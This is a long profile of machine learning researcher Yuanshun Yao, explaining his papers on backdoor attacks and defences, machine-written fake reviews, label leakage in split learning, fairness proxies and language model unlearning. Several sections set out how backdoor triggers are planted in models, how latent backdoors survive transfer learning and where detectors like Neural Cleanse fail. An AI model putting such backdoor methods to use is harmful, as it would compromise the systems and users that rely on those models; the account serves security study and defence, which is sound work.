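# Yuanshun Yao: research career from the University of Chicago to ByteDance and Meta

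## Yao's career and the basic terms of his field

Yuanshun (Kevin) Yao is a machine learning researcher who studies how trained models go wrong and how to repair them. He received his doctorate in computer science from the University of Chicago in 2020, with a dissertation on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and later triggers with a chosen pattern in the input. He then worked on privacy, fairness and language models at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, and had moved to Meta by December 2024. His best-known paper, *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), written with Xiaojun Xu and Yang Liu, covers ways to make a language model stop producing unwanted output by training it against examples of that output.

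### Doctorate

The fullest list of his papers is *Yuanshun Yao*, his page on dblp, a public computer science bibliography. The list runs to July 2024. Its earliest entry is a 2016 paper on detecting abrupt changes in noisy data, from the data-mining conference SDM, with Vipin Kumar among its six authors. The paper is probably his, but the listing alone doesn't prove it, because the entry gives no affiliation for Yao and such pages can mix up people who share a name.

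In 2017 he began publishing with Ben Zhao and Haitao Zheng, who became his doctoral advisers. Two of the first papers were about wireless signals, one compared commercial machine learning services, and one dealt with automated fake reviews. By 2018 the wireless work had ended, and his papers with Zhao and Zheng over the next three years were about attacks on machine learning and defences against them.

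Zhao moved to Chicago from the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2017, according to UChicago News' profile *Ben Zhao*. One of Yao's papers with his two advisers appeared at the World Wide Web conference in April 2017, so the work must go back to 2016, before Zhao's move. Yao therefore probably joined them at Santa Barbara, but where he first enrolled for the doctorate remains uncertain.

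Yao's doctoral dissertation, *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems* (Yao, 2020), is dated August 2020. In it he thanks "Ben and Heather" (Heather is Haitao Zheng) and nine collaborators. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Yuanshun Yao* entry gives a different thesis title, *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, and lists only Zheng as adviser. The dissertation is the better authority on both points.

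Its last chapter is also the closest Yao has come to publishing a personal statement. He writes that he rarely had a project in which more than half of the work ended up in the paper, and that researchers should plan to avoid wasted effort but accept that some is inevitable. He recommends writing thoughts down, because gaps in logic that go unnoticed in conversation tend to show in writing. His rule is that "it's better to be clear and possibly wrong than muddy". He also identifies machine unlearning, then a very new area, as a promising defence against backdoors. His own paper on unlearning in language models came three years later.

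### ByteDance and Meta

Yao had probably joined ByteDance by June 2021, when he released his first preprint with Jiankai Sun, Xin Yang and Chong Wang of that company. It was about vertical federated learning, in which organisations that hold different information about the same people train a model together without pooling that information. He worked mostly on privacy for his first two years there. In October 2022 he released his first paper with Yang Liu, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. That paper was about fairness, but their collaboration soon turned to language models. dblp lists eight new preprints by Yao from the first half of 2024, all co-written with Liu. The February 2024 version of the unlearning paper gives Yao's affiliation as ByteDance Research in San Jose, California.

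Two preprints from the middle of that year narrow down when he left. *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (Di, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists him at ByteDance Research on 11 June, and *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (Rui Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) still lists him there on 16 June. He gave a private e-mail address on the first, but this is weak evidence that he was leaving, since two co-authors from TikTok did the same. The listed affiliations are also weak evidence, because Liu appears under Santa Cruz on one of these preprints and under ByteDance on the other, five days apart.

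*Large Language Model Unlearning* then appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, in December 2024. On the slides, Yao lists himself at Meta GenAI, the company's generative AI group at the time, with a Meta e-mail address and a note that he did the work at ByteDance. The slides cite a preprint from August 2024, so he finished them that month or later. He therefore moved from ByteDance to Meta between mid-June and December 2024, unless the June preprints list an employer he had already left.

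Those slides are the latest evidence of where he works. No known paper from 2025 or 2026 places him at Meta, and his team, duties and present position are unknown. His name appears on a later publication, but the work dates from his ByteDance years. Sijia Liu, Yao and a dozen others wrote the survey *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) cites the journal version.

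| Period | Employer or university | Main collaborators | Principal publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Not stated | Xi C. Chen, Vipin Kumar | Paper on detecting abrupt changes in noisy data (SDM 2016) |
| 2017–2020 | University of Chicago, possibly UC Santa Barbara before it | Ben Zhao, Haitao Zheng, Bolun Wang, Bimal Viswanath, Huiying Li, Emily Wenger | *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems* (CCS 2017); *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (USENIX Security 2018); *Neural Cleanse* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2019); *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (CCS 2019); *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (CVPR 2021) |
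| About 2021–2024 | ByteDance | Jiankai Sun, Xin Yang, Chong Wang, Hang Li, Yang Liu, Xiaojun Xu | *Differentially Private Multi-Party Data Release for Linear Regression* (UAI 2022); *DPAUC* (AAAI 2023); *Weak Proxies Are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (ICML 2023); *Large Language Model Unlearning* (NeurIPS 2024); *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (*Nature Machine Intelligence* 2025) |
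| By December 2024 | Meta GenAI | None known | None known for work done there |

Two other researchers called Yao publish on the same subject. Jin Yao is first author of *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models*, a separate paper that often appears next to Yuanshun Yao's in reference lists, for example in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024). Yuguang Yao is even easier to confuse with him because they share a first initial and are both authors of the 2024 survey.

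### How a model learns

In the dissertation, Yao describes supervised learning as using pairs of inputs and desired outputs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), to find a function f that predicts y from x, including for inputs outside the collection. A neural network is one form f can take. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which combines the numbers it receives from the previous layer and passes the result on. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number called a weight. Training means finding good values for all the weights, which researchers write together as θ.

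The loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from the desired one. For a model that assigns probabilities to answers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. If that probability was 0.9, the loss on that example is about 0.11. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so a model that is confidently wrong has a much higher loss than one that is unsure.

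Gradient descent is the method for bringing the loss down. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The computer moves every weight a little way against its slope and then repeats the process:

θ_new = θ − ε · ∇L(θ)

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and ε is a small number that sets the size of the step. For example, a toy model might have a single weight θ and a loss of (θ − 3)². At θ = 5 the loss is 4 and the slope is 4. With ε = 0.1 the weight moves to 4.6 and the loss falls to 2.56. Further steps move the weight towards 3, where the loss is zero. Training a real network updates millions or billions of weights at once, usually with slopes estimated from a small batch of examples at each step.

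Gradient ascent changes the minus sign in the gradient descent update to a plus, so the loss goes up instead of down. This makes the outputs in the chosen examples less likely, and Yao's unlearning work relies on it. Di and colleagues point out that when a model has learned an example very well, its loss and gradient on that example are close to zero, so each ascent step changes the model very little.

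Most engineers start with a large model that somebody else has trained, rather than training one from scratch, and run more gradient descent on a smaller, more specific set of examples. This is called fine-tuning, or transfer learning when the new task differs from the old one. In the version Yao studied, the new model copies every layer of the old one except the last, gets a new output layer, and may keep its early layers frozen during further training. This saves data and computing time, but the new model also inherits whatever is in the frozen layers, including any flaws.

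### Language models, alignment and RLHF

A language model is a network that predicts text piece by piece. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and goes again. The probability of a whole response y is therefore a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

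Pretraining is gradient descent on this prediction task over a very large body of text. The loss rewards the model for matching the text, whatever its content. A model trained on insults, private details and bad medical advice can reproduce them, and the prediction loss treats them the same as any other text.

Alignment means making a model behave as its developers and users intend, which includes not producing harmful output. Rui Zheng and colleagues describe it as ensuring that a model can follow instructions, understand what people mean and respect social values. These aims can conflict. For example, a user may ask for instructions that the developer wants the model to withhold, and a training method has to express the choice between helping and refusing in numbers.

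The standard method in Yao's papers is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Rui Zheng and colleagues divide it into three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of the responses developers want.

In the second stage, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. For a prompt that asks for illegal information, the better response would normally be a refusal. The developers use these choices to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives a response a score r. Its loss on each pair is

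−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.1. Only the gap between the scores matters, so the reward model learns which of two answers people would prefer and has no absolute scale of quality.

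The third stage is the reinforcement learning proper. The language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the model after the first stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they match. β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from π₀. Without that penalty, the language model could learn to produce odd text that scores well, because the reward model only approximates human judgement.

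RLHF is still a prominent approach, according to *WeChat-YATT* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent on software for training models. But it needs good example responses, many human comparisons and a second network to do the scoring, and the language model has to generate new text throughout the last stage of training. Rui Zheng and colleagues add that the result depends heavily on the prompts. If the developers' prompts leave out situations that users bring, the model may do badly in those situations.

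Yao, Xu and Liu proposed unlearning as an alternative because of this expense. In an earlier version of their paper, for a 2023 NeurIPS workshop, they argued that examples of bad output are cheaper to collect than the good ones RLHF requires, and that training against them costs about as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

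## Doctoral research on attacks and defences in machine learning

Four papers from 2017 to 2019 contain most of Yao's doctoral work on security. He was first author of two, one on machine-written fake reviews and one on backdoors that survive transfer learning. He was second author to Bolun Wang of the University of California, Santa Barbara, on the other two, which presented the backdoor detector Neural Cleanse and an attack on transfer learning.

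### Fake restaurant reviews

Crowdturfing means paying groups of people to do dishonest things online, such as reviewing restaurants they have never visited. Buyers had to pay for each review, between $1 and $10 on Yelp by one estimate, and hired writers tended to post in bursts that exposed them. In *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017) tested whether a neural network could write the reviews instead. They assumed an attacker with a public collection of real reviews and enough computing power to train a network. They looked only at the text, although a review site can also check an account's history, its IP address and the time of posting.

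They used a recurrent neural network, which reads text one character at a time and keeps a memory of what came before. It learned to predict the next character from 617,000 five-star restaurant reviews. Training took about 72 hours on one graphics card. Repeatedly sampling from the network's predictions produced new reviews. Raising a setting called the temperature made the text livelier and less repetitive but introduced more mistakes. A second program then replaced the food words with ones that suited the target restaurant.

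Existing detectors performed poorly on the generated reviews. The researchers trained a classifier on 77 language features, using Yelp's own filter to label fake reviews in the training data. At the highest temperature, it caught 58% of the generated reviews, but only 18% of the reviews it flagged were generated, compared with about 12% if it had flagged reviews at random. A plagiarism checker set to pass 95% of real reviews also passed 96% of the generated ones.

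People were not much better at spotting the generated reviews. In 594 usable surveys, paid workers each read 20 reviews of a restaurant, up to five of them generated, and marked the ones they thought were fake. At the sampling temperature where they did worst, they caught 16% of the generated reviews, and 41% of the reviews they marked were generated. Repetition made them more suspicious than spelling or grammar mistakes did. In a second survey, workers rated the usefulness of the reviews they believed were real. Generated reviews averaged 3.15 out of 5 and real ones 3.28.

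The proposed defence relies on the RNN's limited memory. A network of fixed size can't retain everything about 304 million characters of text, so the order of characters in its output differs slightly from human writing, even when vocabulary and grammar look normal. The review site trains one RNN on known generated reviews and another on real ones. It runs each new review through both and computes

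average of log [ P_fake(next character) / P_real(next character) ]

over all the characters. If the average is above zero, the RNN trained on fakes predicts the review better, and the site flags it.

Trained on 120,000 reviews of each kind, this detector had an F-score of 0.98 at the highest temperature. (The F-score combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged reviews that are fake, and a perfect score is 1.) The classifier based on language features scored 0.55 with the same training data. With only 1,000 reviews of each kind, the new detector scored 0.80, and a minimum length of 300 characters raised that to 0.86. Attackers could respond with a larger network, but going from 1,024 to 2,048 units lowered detection by only 2.7% and increased training time by 435%.

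That cost argument is much weaker now because it depends on attackers training their own small network, and they can now use a much larger language model that somebody else has trained. The detector also needs samples of the attacker's output. Other researchers had already simplified the attack in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019). Their method generates many reviews from one whole review and discards those with the wrong sentiment, without swapping words.

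### Inherited weaknesses in transfer learning

In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) moved from text to images and studied transfer learning, in which a new "student" model is built from a public "teacher" model. The attacker can download the teacher but can't see the student's weights or training data. The attacker tries to make an adversarial example, an image with changes too slight for people to notice that cause a model to misclassify it.

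The weakness lies in the frozen layers, which are identical in both models. Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. If an altered photo of one person produces the same values at the last frozen layer as a photo of someone else, the later layers cannot distinguish the two photos, however well the student's owner trained them. In practice the match is only approximate, because the changes to the photo have to be invisible.

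The attack's success therefore depended on how much of the teacher model the student model kept. A targeted attack has to produce one chosen wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer.

| Student's task | Frozen layers | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
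| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

Most users of transfer learning lack the data to retrain every layer as a defence. When the researchers cut the face training set from 90 images per person to 50, freezing two fewer layers reduced the student's accuracy to 19.1%, while a student with only its last layer retrained still reached 97.69%. Light retraining may not help either. Targeted attacks succeeded 87.4% of the time against a student built from the tutorial for PyTorch, a software library that Facebook first developed. All of that student's layers were retrained, but the training was short and gentle and probably barely changed the weights. Students built with Google's and Microsoft's tools were also vulnerable when only the last layer was retrained. The researchers attacked no deployed systems and told all three companies before publication.

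They considered three defences. The simplest deletes random pixels from each incoming image, classifies it three times and takes a majority vote. For faces, this reduced the success rate of targeted attacks to 30.3% with an accuracy of 91.4%, but 92.47% of untargeted attacks still worked. It was useless for irises, where deleting 2% of the pixels cut accuracy to 51.93%. Attackers can also account for the deletions when they prepare the image.

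The best defence retrains the student so that its internal values move away from the teacher's. It minimises the usual classification loss subject to

Σ ‖ |W| ∘ (T(x) − S(x)) ‖ > D

Here T(x) and S(x) are the teacher's and student's values at the last copied layer for a training image x. |W| gives more weight to neurons with strong connections to the next layer, ∘ multiplies the two lists item by item, and D is the minimum distance, which the owner can raise until accuracy starts to fall. For faces, the success rate of targeted attacks fell from 92.6% to 30.87%, while accuracy fell from 98.55% to 95.69%. For irises, targeted success fell to 12.6% and accuracy rose from 88.27% to 91.0%. The face model took two hours to train instead of several minutes. Untargeted attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time on both tasks, so this defence suits a face-recognition lock, where the danger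 is that an attacker is mistaken for a particular person, better than a system in which any error is dangerous.

The third idea was to train several students from different teachers and combine their predictions by vote. Wang and colleagues did not test it, and noted that other researchers had already fooled groups of models in a different setting.

Later attacks required even less information about the student model. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (ICLR 2020) describes an attack that requires only the public pre-trained model. *Headless Horseman* (2020) describes an attack that required no knowledge of the student's labels and lowered an image classifier's accuracy by over 40%.

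### Neural Cleanse

The pattern that activates a backdoor, called the trigger, can be as simple as a small white square in the corner of a photo. In an earlier attack, BadNets, the attacker adds the trigger to some training images and changes their labels to one chosen target. The trained model still handles ordinary images correctly, so standard tests don't reveal the backdoor. Unlike an adversarial example, which works on one image and doesn't change the model, a trigger works on almost any image, but only after the attacker has tampered with the model.

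*Neural Cleanse* (2019), by Wang, Yao and colleagues, is designed for a defender who has received a finished model from an outside source. The defender has the model, some correctly labelled images and computing power, but not the poisoned training data. In his dissertation, Yao describes two approaches the group tried first, one based on the values of individual neurons and the other on which weights had the steepest gradients. The method they settled on measures how much of an image has to change before the model gives a particular label. Getting the model to label every photo "person A" should normally take a large change, but if a backdoor leads to A, a change no bigger than the trigger is enough.

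#### Searching for the smallest trigger

The defender takes each label y in turn and looks for the smallest pattern that sends all images to it. Adding a pattern to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Δ holds the colours of the pattern. The mask m has a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel, where 0 leaves the pixel alone and 1 replaces it completely. Gradient descent then finds the m and Δ that minimise

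ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over the defender's clean images. In the first term, f(x′) is the model's prediction and ℓ is its loss when the desired answer is y, so this term is small when the pattern works. |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. λ sets the balance between the two, and the program adjusts it so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images. A model with 43 labels yields 43 candidate triggers, each with a size |m|.

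#### Flagging the suspicious label

The next step is to see whether one candidate is abnormally small. The test uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. Each label's anomaly index is

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The defender flags any label with an index above 2 and a trigger smaller than the median.

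Suppose a model has seven labels with trigger sizes of 104, 90, 20, 111, 95, 82 and 100 pixels. The median is 95. The distances from it are 9, 5, 75, 16, 0, 13 and 5, and their median, the MAD, is 9. The third label scores 75 / (1.4826 × 9), or about 5.6, so the defender flags it. The label with 82 pixels scores about 1.0 and passes. Using the mean and standard deviation instead would give the third label a score only a little above 2, because its small trigger lowers the mean and increases the standard deviation.

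Wang and colleagues tested six infected models. They added backdoors to four of them, which recognised digits, traffic signs and two sets of faces, using a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger. The other two were face models from the Trojan Attack, an earlier method whose trigger is designed to activate particular neurons. All six infected models scored above 3, and the clean versions scored below 2. The test identified the infected label in all six, but it also flagged 23 uninfected labels in a model of 1,283 faces and one in a Trojan model. The full search on the 1,283-face model took 5.2 hours. Stopping the search early, then finishing it only for the most likely labels and a random sample, cut this to 1.3 hours.

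When the original trigger was a white square, the recovered trigger appeared in the right place and looked roughly similar. In the two Trojan models, it appeared in a different place and was smaller than the original, by a factor of about eleven in one model and six in the other. It still activated the backdoor, but the mismatch caused problems for two of the three repairs.

#### Filtering, pruning and unlearning

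The first repair is a filter that rejects any input that activates certain neurons above a threshold. These are the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most strongly to the recovered trigger. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed under 1.63% of triggered images in the white-square models, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan models.

Pruning sets the output of those neurons to zero, starting with the ones that respond most, until the recovered trigger stops working. In the traffic-sign model, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer nearly eliminated the attack but reduced accuracy by 5.06%. Pruning the last convolutional layer, one of the earlier layers that pick out local patterns, worked better. It cut the attack's success rate to below 1% in all four white-square models and reduced accuracy by less than 0.8%. In one Trojan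 model, though, the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time with 30% of the neurons pruned.

The third repair, which the researchers call unlearning, worked best overall. The defender takes 10% of the clean training images, adds the recovered trigger to a fifth of them and keeps the correct labels. The model then trains on this set for one pass, so it learns to give the right answer even when the trigger is there. One face model had so little training data that the researchers used all of it. They also ran a control with only clean images.

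| Model | Accuracy before → after | Attack success before → after | Attack success after the clean-image control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.54% → 97.69% | 99.90% → 0.57% | 93.37% |
| Traffic signs | 96.51% → 92.91% | 97.40% → 0.14% | 95.69% |
| Faces (1,283 people) | 97.50% → 97.90% | 97.20% → 6.70% | 95.10% |
| Faces (65 people) | 95.69% → 97.38% | 97.03% → 6.09% | 93.30% |
| Trojan, square trigger | 70.80% → 79.20% | 99.90% → 3.70% | 10.91% |
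| Trojan, watermark trigger | 71.40% → 78.80% | 97.60% → 0.00% | 0.00% |

Finding the trigger matters because ordinary retraining, used as the control, left the white-square backdoors almost intact, although it nearly disabled the Trojan ones. Unlearning took more computing than pruning, but 10 to 100 times less than training a new model. False alarms did little harm, since repairing labels that the detector had flagged by mistake lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

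This is an early use of "unlearning" in Yao's work. The method here uses ordinary gradient descent to move the model towards correct answers, whereas his later language model paper uses gradient ascent to move a model away from bad ones.

#### Where the detector fails

Wang and colleagues found several limits to their own method. In the traffic-sign model, detection failed once the square trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels in a 32 by 32 image, because it no longer looked abnormally small. Detection also failed when more than 8 of the 43 labels had backdoors, because small triggers were no longer unusual. The search for triggers still worked, and unlearning every label's trigger as a precaution cut average attack success to 2.83% even with all 43 labels infected. If several triggers lead to the same label, one run finds only one of them, but three rounds of detection and repair reduced the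 attack success of nine such triggers to below 5%.

A backdoor that works only on images from certain classes is harder to find because the defender has to search every pair of starting and target labels. The researchers tested only one pair, in the digit model. All their experiments used images.

Later researchers identified backdoors that trigger reconstruction misses. In 2021, Zhu, Ning and colleagues described sample-targeted backdoors, which make the model misclassify one or a few specific images and use no trigger, so there is nothing to reconstruct. In 2022, a Rutgers group led by a different Wang (Wang, Mei and colleagues) pointed out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that existing methods of this kind look for a fixed pattern of pixels. They therefore miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image, which may alter every pixel and differ from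 picture to picture. Some poor results may simply come from wrong settings, which the developers warn on the *Neural Cleanse* code page can lead to bad detection and repair, as they have seen themselves.

### Latent and physical backdoors

Transfer learning normally destroys a backdoor because the student model discards the teacher model's last layer, including the label that the trigger targets. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) showed in *Regula Sub-rosa*, the preprint of *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, that a backdoor can survive this process. The attacker publishes an infected teacher that has no label for the eventual target, and never touches the student or its data. The backdoor stays inactive until a user builds a student that includes the target, perhaps months later.

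The principle is the same as in the 2018 attack. The attacker links the trigger to the internal values that images of the target produce in layers students usually freeze, rather than to a label. A student that later learns to recognise the target from those values also learns to respond to the trigger. Testing the teacher's labels can't find the backdoor, because the target isn't among them.

With up to 50 images of the target, the attack succeeded at least 96.6% of the time on digits, traffic signs, faces and irises. With a single image, average success ranged from 46.6% for digits to 92.4% for faces. Yao and colleagues describe the students' accuracy as comparable to that of students from a clean teacher, which is true of three tasks, but the face model's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 91.8%, a drop a careful user might notice. In more realistic tests, the attack succeeded 100% of the time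 with smartphone photos of stop signs and 99.8% of the time with online photos of a single target politician. Success fell to 60% when one teacher carried backdoors for nine politicians.

They tested four defences on the face model, and only one worked:

- Neural Cleanse can't examine the teacher, which lacks the target label. On the student, it recovered a pattern very different from the real trigger. The researchers' explanation is that it searches from the image all the way to the final label, while this backdoor acts on a layer in between.
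- Fine-Pruning removes the neurons that contribute least to normal answers and then retrains the model. The attack began to weaken only after a quarter of the neurons had gone. The cost in accuracy is unclear, because the main text says accuracy fell below 11.5% and a caption describes a reduction of 11%.
- Blurring each image disrupts the trigger, but bringing attack success below 20% also brought accuracy below 65%.
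- Retraining more layers than the teacher's publisher recommends removed the backdoor completely, provided that the retraining reached a layer earlier than the one holding the trigger.

The user doesn't know which layer that is. Retraining every layer would be safest, but accuracy drops when there is too little data, as in the 2018 study. Yao and colleagues suggest finding the earliest layer an attacker could realistically use, if necessary by simulating the attack on the downloaded teacher, and retraining from that layer onward. An attacker with more data and computing power might still reach an earlier layer.

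Li, a co-author, returned to the subject in a Chicago dissertation, *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Networks in the Wild* (2023). It covers models that owners regularly update as the data change, and proposes a training strategy that makes backdoors much less likely to survive the updates, with negligible overhead.

Yao was also fourth author of a CVPR 2021 study, led by Emily Wenger, of physical objects as triggers for attacks on face recognition. In his dissertation's version, large objects worn on the face, small dots and face tattoos worked well, but earrings did not, because they are not on the face.

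## ByteDance research on privacy, fairness and alignment

At ByteDance, Yao published first on privacy, then on fairness, and then on language models, which were the subject of six of his eight preprints from the first half of 2024. He was first author of only four of the ByteDance preprints that dblp lists: two on explaining recommendations, one on the causes of unfairness, and *Large Language Model Unlearning*. He was usually second or third author on the rest, so their ideas can't be credited to him alone.

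### Label leakage in vertical federated learning

Suppose an advertising platform knows which pages people looked at, and a shop knows which of them bought something. They want to train a model together to predict purchases. The purchase is the label, the answer the model learns to predict, and the shop wants to keep it private.

Yao and his colleagues studied split learning, which cuts a neural network into two parts so that two parties can train it together without sending each other raw data. For example, a platform runs the first part for each person and sends a shop the result, a list of numbers called an embedding. The shop runs the second part, compares the prediction with the real label and sends back the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding. The platform needs this gradient to update its own weights.

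The gradient can still give the label away. If p is the predicted probability of a purchase, and y is 1 for a buyer and 0 for anyone else, the gradient is

(p − y) × (slope of the model's score with respect to the embedding)

Purchases are rare, so p is usually small. At p = 0.1, the first factor is −0.9 for a buyer and 0.1 for a non-buyer, so the buyer's gradient is nine times as long and points the opposite way. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (2021), by Oscar Li, Jiankai Sun and others, had already described attacks that use the length and direction of gradients. It also gives a medical diagnosis as an example of a label at risk.

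Yang, Yao and colleagues measured the leak on Avazu, a public dataset of advertising clicks, in *Differentially Private Label Protection in Split Learning* (2022). They used AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An attack based on gradient length scored 0.99. A stronger attack, which assumes that the platform knows the weights in the shop's part of the network, scored 1.00. The paper lists Yao second of five authors, while dblp lists him third.

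#### Adding noise in one direction

The stronger attack works out two possible gradients, g₀ for a non-buyer and g₁ for a buyer, and checks which is closer to the one the shop sent. Only noise along the line between g₀ and g₁ can affect the answer. The shop therefore calculates both gradients itself and sends

g_y + u · (g_{1−y} − g_y)

Here g_y is the true gradient, g_{1−y} is the gradient for the opposite label, and u is a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution centred on zero. The average magnitude of u is 1/ε, so a smaller ε means more noise. If u is 1, the shop sends the gradient for the wrong label. The shop also adds noise to the updates of its own weights.

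This gives a formal guarantee called differential privacy. Changing one person's label can change the probability of any set of messages by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1. The cost is a less accurate model:

| Noise | AUC of the stronger attack | AUC of the model on new data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0000 | 0.7523 |
| ε = 10 | 0.9622 | 0.7518 |
| ε = 1 | 0.6961 | 0.7416 |
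| ε = 0.1 | 0.5237 | 0.6689 |

At ε = 1 the model loses only 1.4% of its AUC, but the attacker still does much better than chance. Adding enough protection to bring the attack close to guessing lowers the AUC by about 11%. The attack based on gradient length scored only 0.58 at ε = 1, so a company that tested only that attack would overestimate its protection.

In their abstract, Yang and colleagues claim that their method balances privacy and accuracy better than simpler methods, but in their results section they describe the balance as similar to that of ordinary Gaussian noise, which spreads in every direction. The method's clearer advantage is that it satisfies this strict form of differential privacy, which Gaussian noise can't.

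#### Leaks through the embedding

In *Label Leakage and Protection from Forward Embedding in Vertical Federated Learning*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022) showed the same month that protecting the gradients is not enough. Yao is third of the four authors. The embeddings of buyers and non-buyers move apart during training, so the platform can sort its own embeddings into two clusters and assume that the smaller one contains the buyers. On Criteo, a dataset of about 45 million advertising records, this attack had an AUC of about 0.78, or about 0.75 when the shop used either of two earlier defences.

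Their defence changes the loss that the shop minimises to

prediction loss + α · log dCor(embeddings, labels)

dCor is the distance correlation, which is zero only when the embeddings and labels are independent. With α between 0.002 and 0.005, the attack fell to about 0.5 and the model's AUC stayed near 0.78. Larger values forced the shop to use a bigger network. At α = 0.03, the model's AUC was 0.71 if the shop's part had one layer and 0.75 if it had three.

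Even with an attack score of 0.5, the embeddings must still contain information about the labels, because the shop can predict labels from them almost as well as before. A better attack might extract this information, especially if the platform knew some of the labels.

*LADSG* (2025) describes a system that combines several defences. It substitutes fake gradients, hides the original labels during training and looks for abnormal gradients. Across six datasets, the system reduced the success of attacks by up to 60%, while accuracy fell by less than 5%.

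### Measuring fairness without knowing people's groups

An organisation may want to check whether its model treats racial groups differently but have no record of anyone's race. A common solution is a proxy, a second model that guesses race from other information. Meta, for example, has estimated race from US zip codes. In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) studied how inaccurate such estimates are and how to correct them. Yao is the second of five authors and shares equal credit with Zhaowei Zhu.

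Their main measure of unfairness is the demographic parity gap. For two groups and a model that answers yes or no, it is

| P(yes | group 1) − P(yes | group 2) |

Suppose a lender approves 60% of group 1 and 30% of group 2, a gap of 30 points. The groups are equal in size, and a proxy identifies a person's group correctly 70% of the time, whether or not the lender approved that person. Of the people the proxy puts in group 1, 70% belong to that group and 30% belong to group 2, so their approval rate is 51%. The rate for the people it puts in group 2 is 39%. The measured gap is therefore 12 points, which makes the lender seem much fairer than it is.

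If the lender knows how often the proxy is wrong, it can undo the mixing. In this example, it divides 12 by (0.7 − 0.3) to recover the original 30. With more groups or unequal error rates, the correction requires inverting a matrix of the proxy's error rates.

#### Why three proxies are enough

Zhu and colleagues estimate the error rates without knowing anyone's true group by comparing three proxies. If there are two groups and the proxies are equally accurate, the three unknowns are the share of people in group 1 and the proxies' error rate for each group. The lender calculates the share of people who get zero, one, two or three votes for group 1. Because those four shares add up to 1, they provide three independent equations, which is enough to solve for the unknowns; two proxies would provide only two equations.

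The proxies need to be only slightly better than guessing, but their mistakes must be independent, which is harder to arrange. Three proxies that all rely on surnames will tend to be wrong about the same people, and the equations will then count their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues recommend proxies trained on different data sources.

#### Measured error

They tested the correction on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, with race as the hidden group, and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, with gender as the hidden group. The errors below are percentages of the true gap. One version of the correction uses the same proxy error rates for everyone, and the other estimates them separately for each prediction the model makes.

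| Data | Proxy accuracy | Uncorrected error | Corrected, same rates | Corrected, separate rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, seven models | 68.85% | 41–51% | 11–31% | 15–45% |
| CelebA | 82.44% | 7.37% | 20.58% | 5.05% |
| CelebA | 75.54% | 30.21% | 24.25% | 13.10% |
| CelebA | 65.36% | 51.32% | 19.42% | 10.47% |
| CelebA | 58.45% | 77.76% | 9.41% | 19.80% |

The true gap on COMPAS was about 0.2, so an uncorrected estimate could be off by 0.08 to 0.1. Correction improved the estimate a lot when the proxy was poor, but the wrong version of the correction made the estimate worse when the proxy was good, as the 82.44% row shows.

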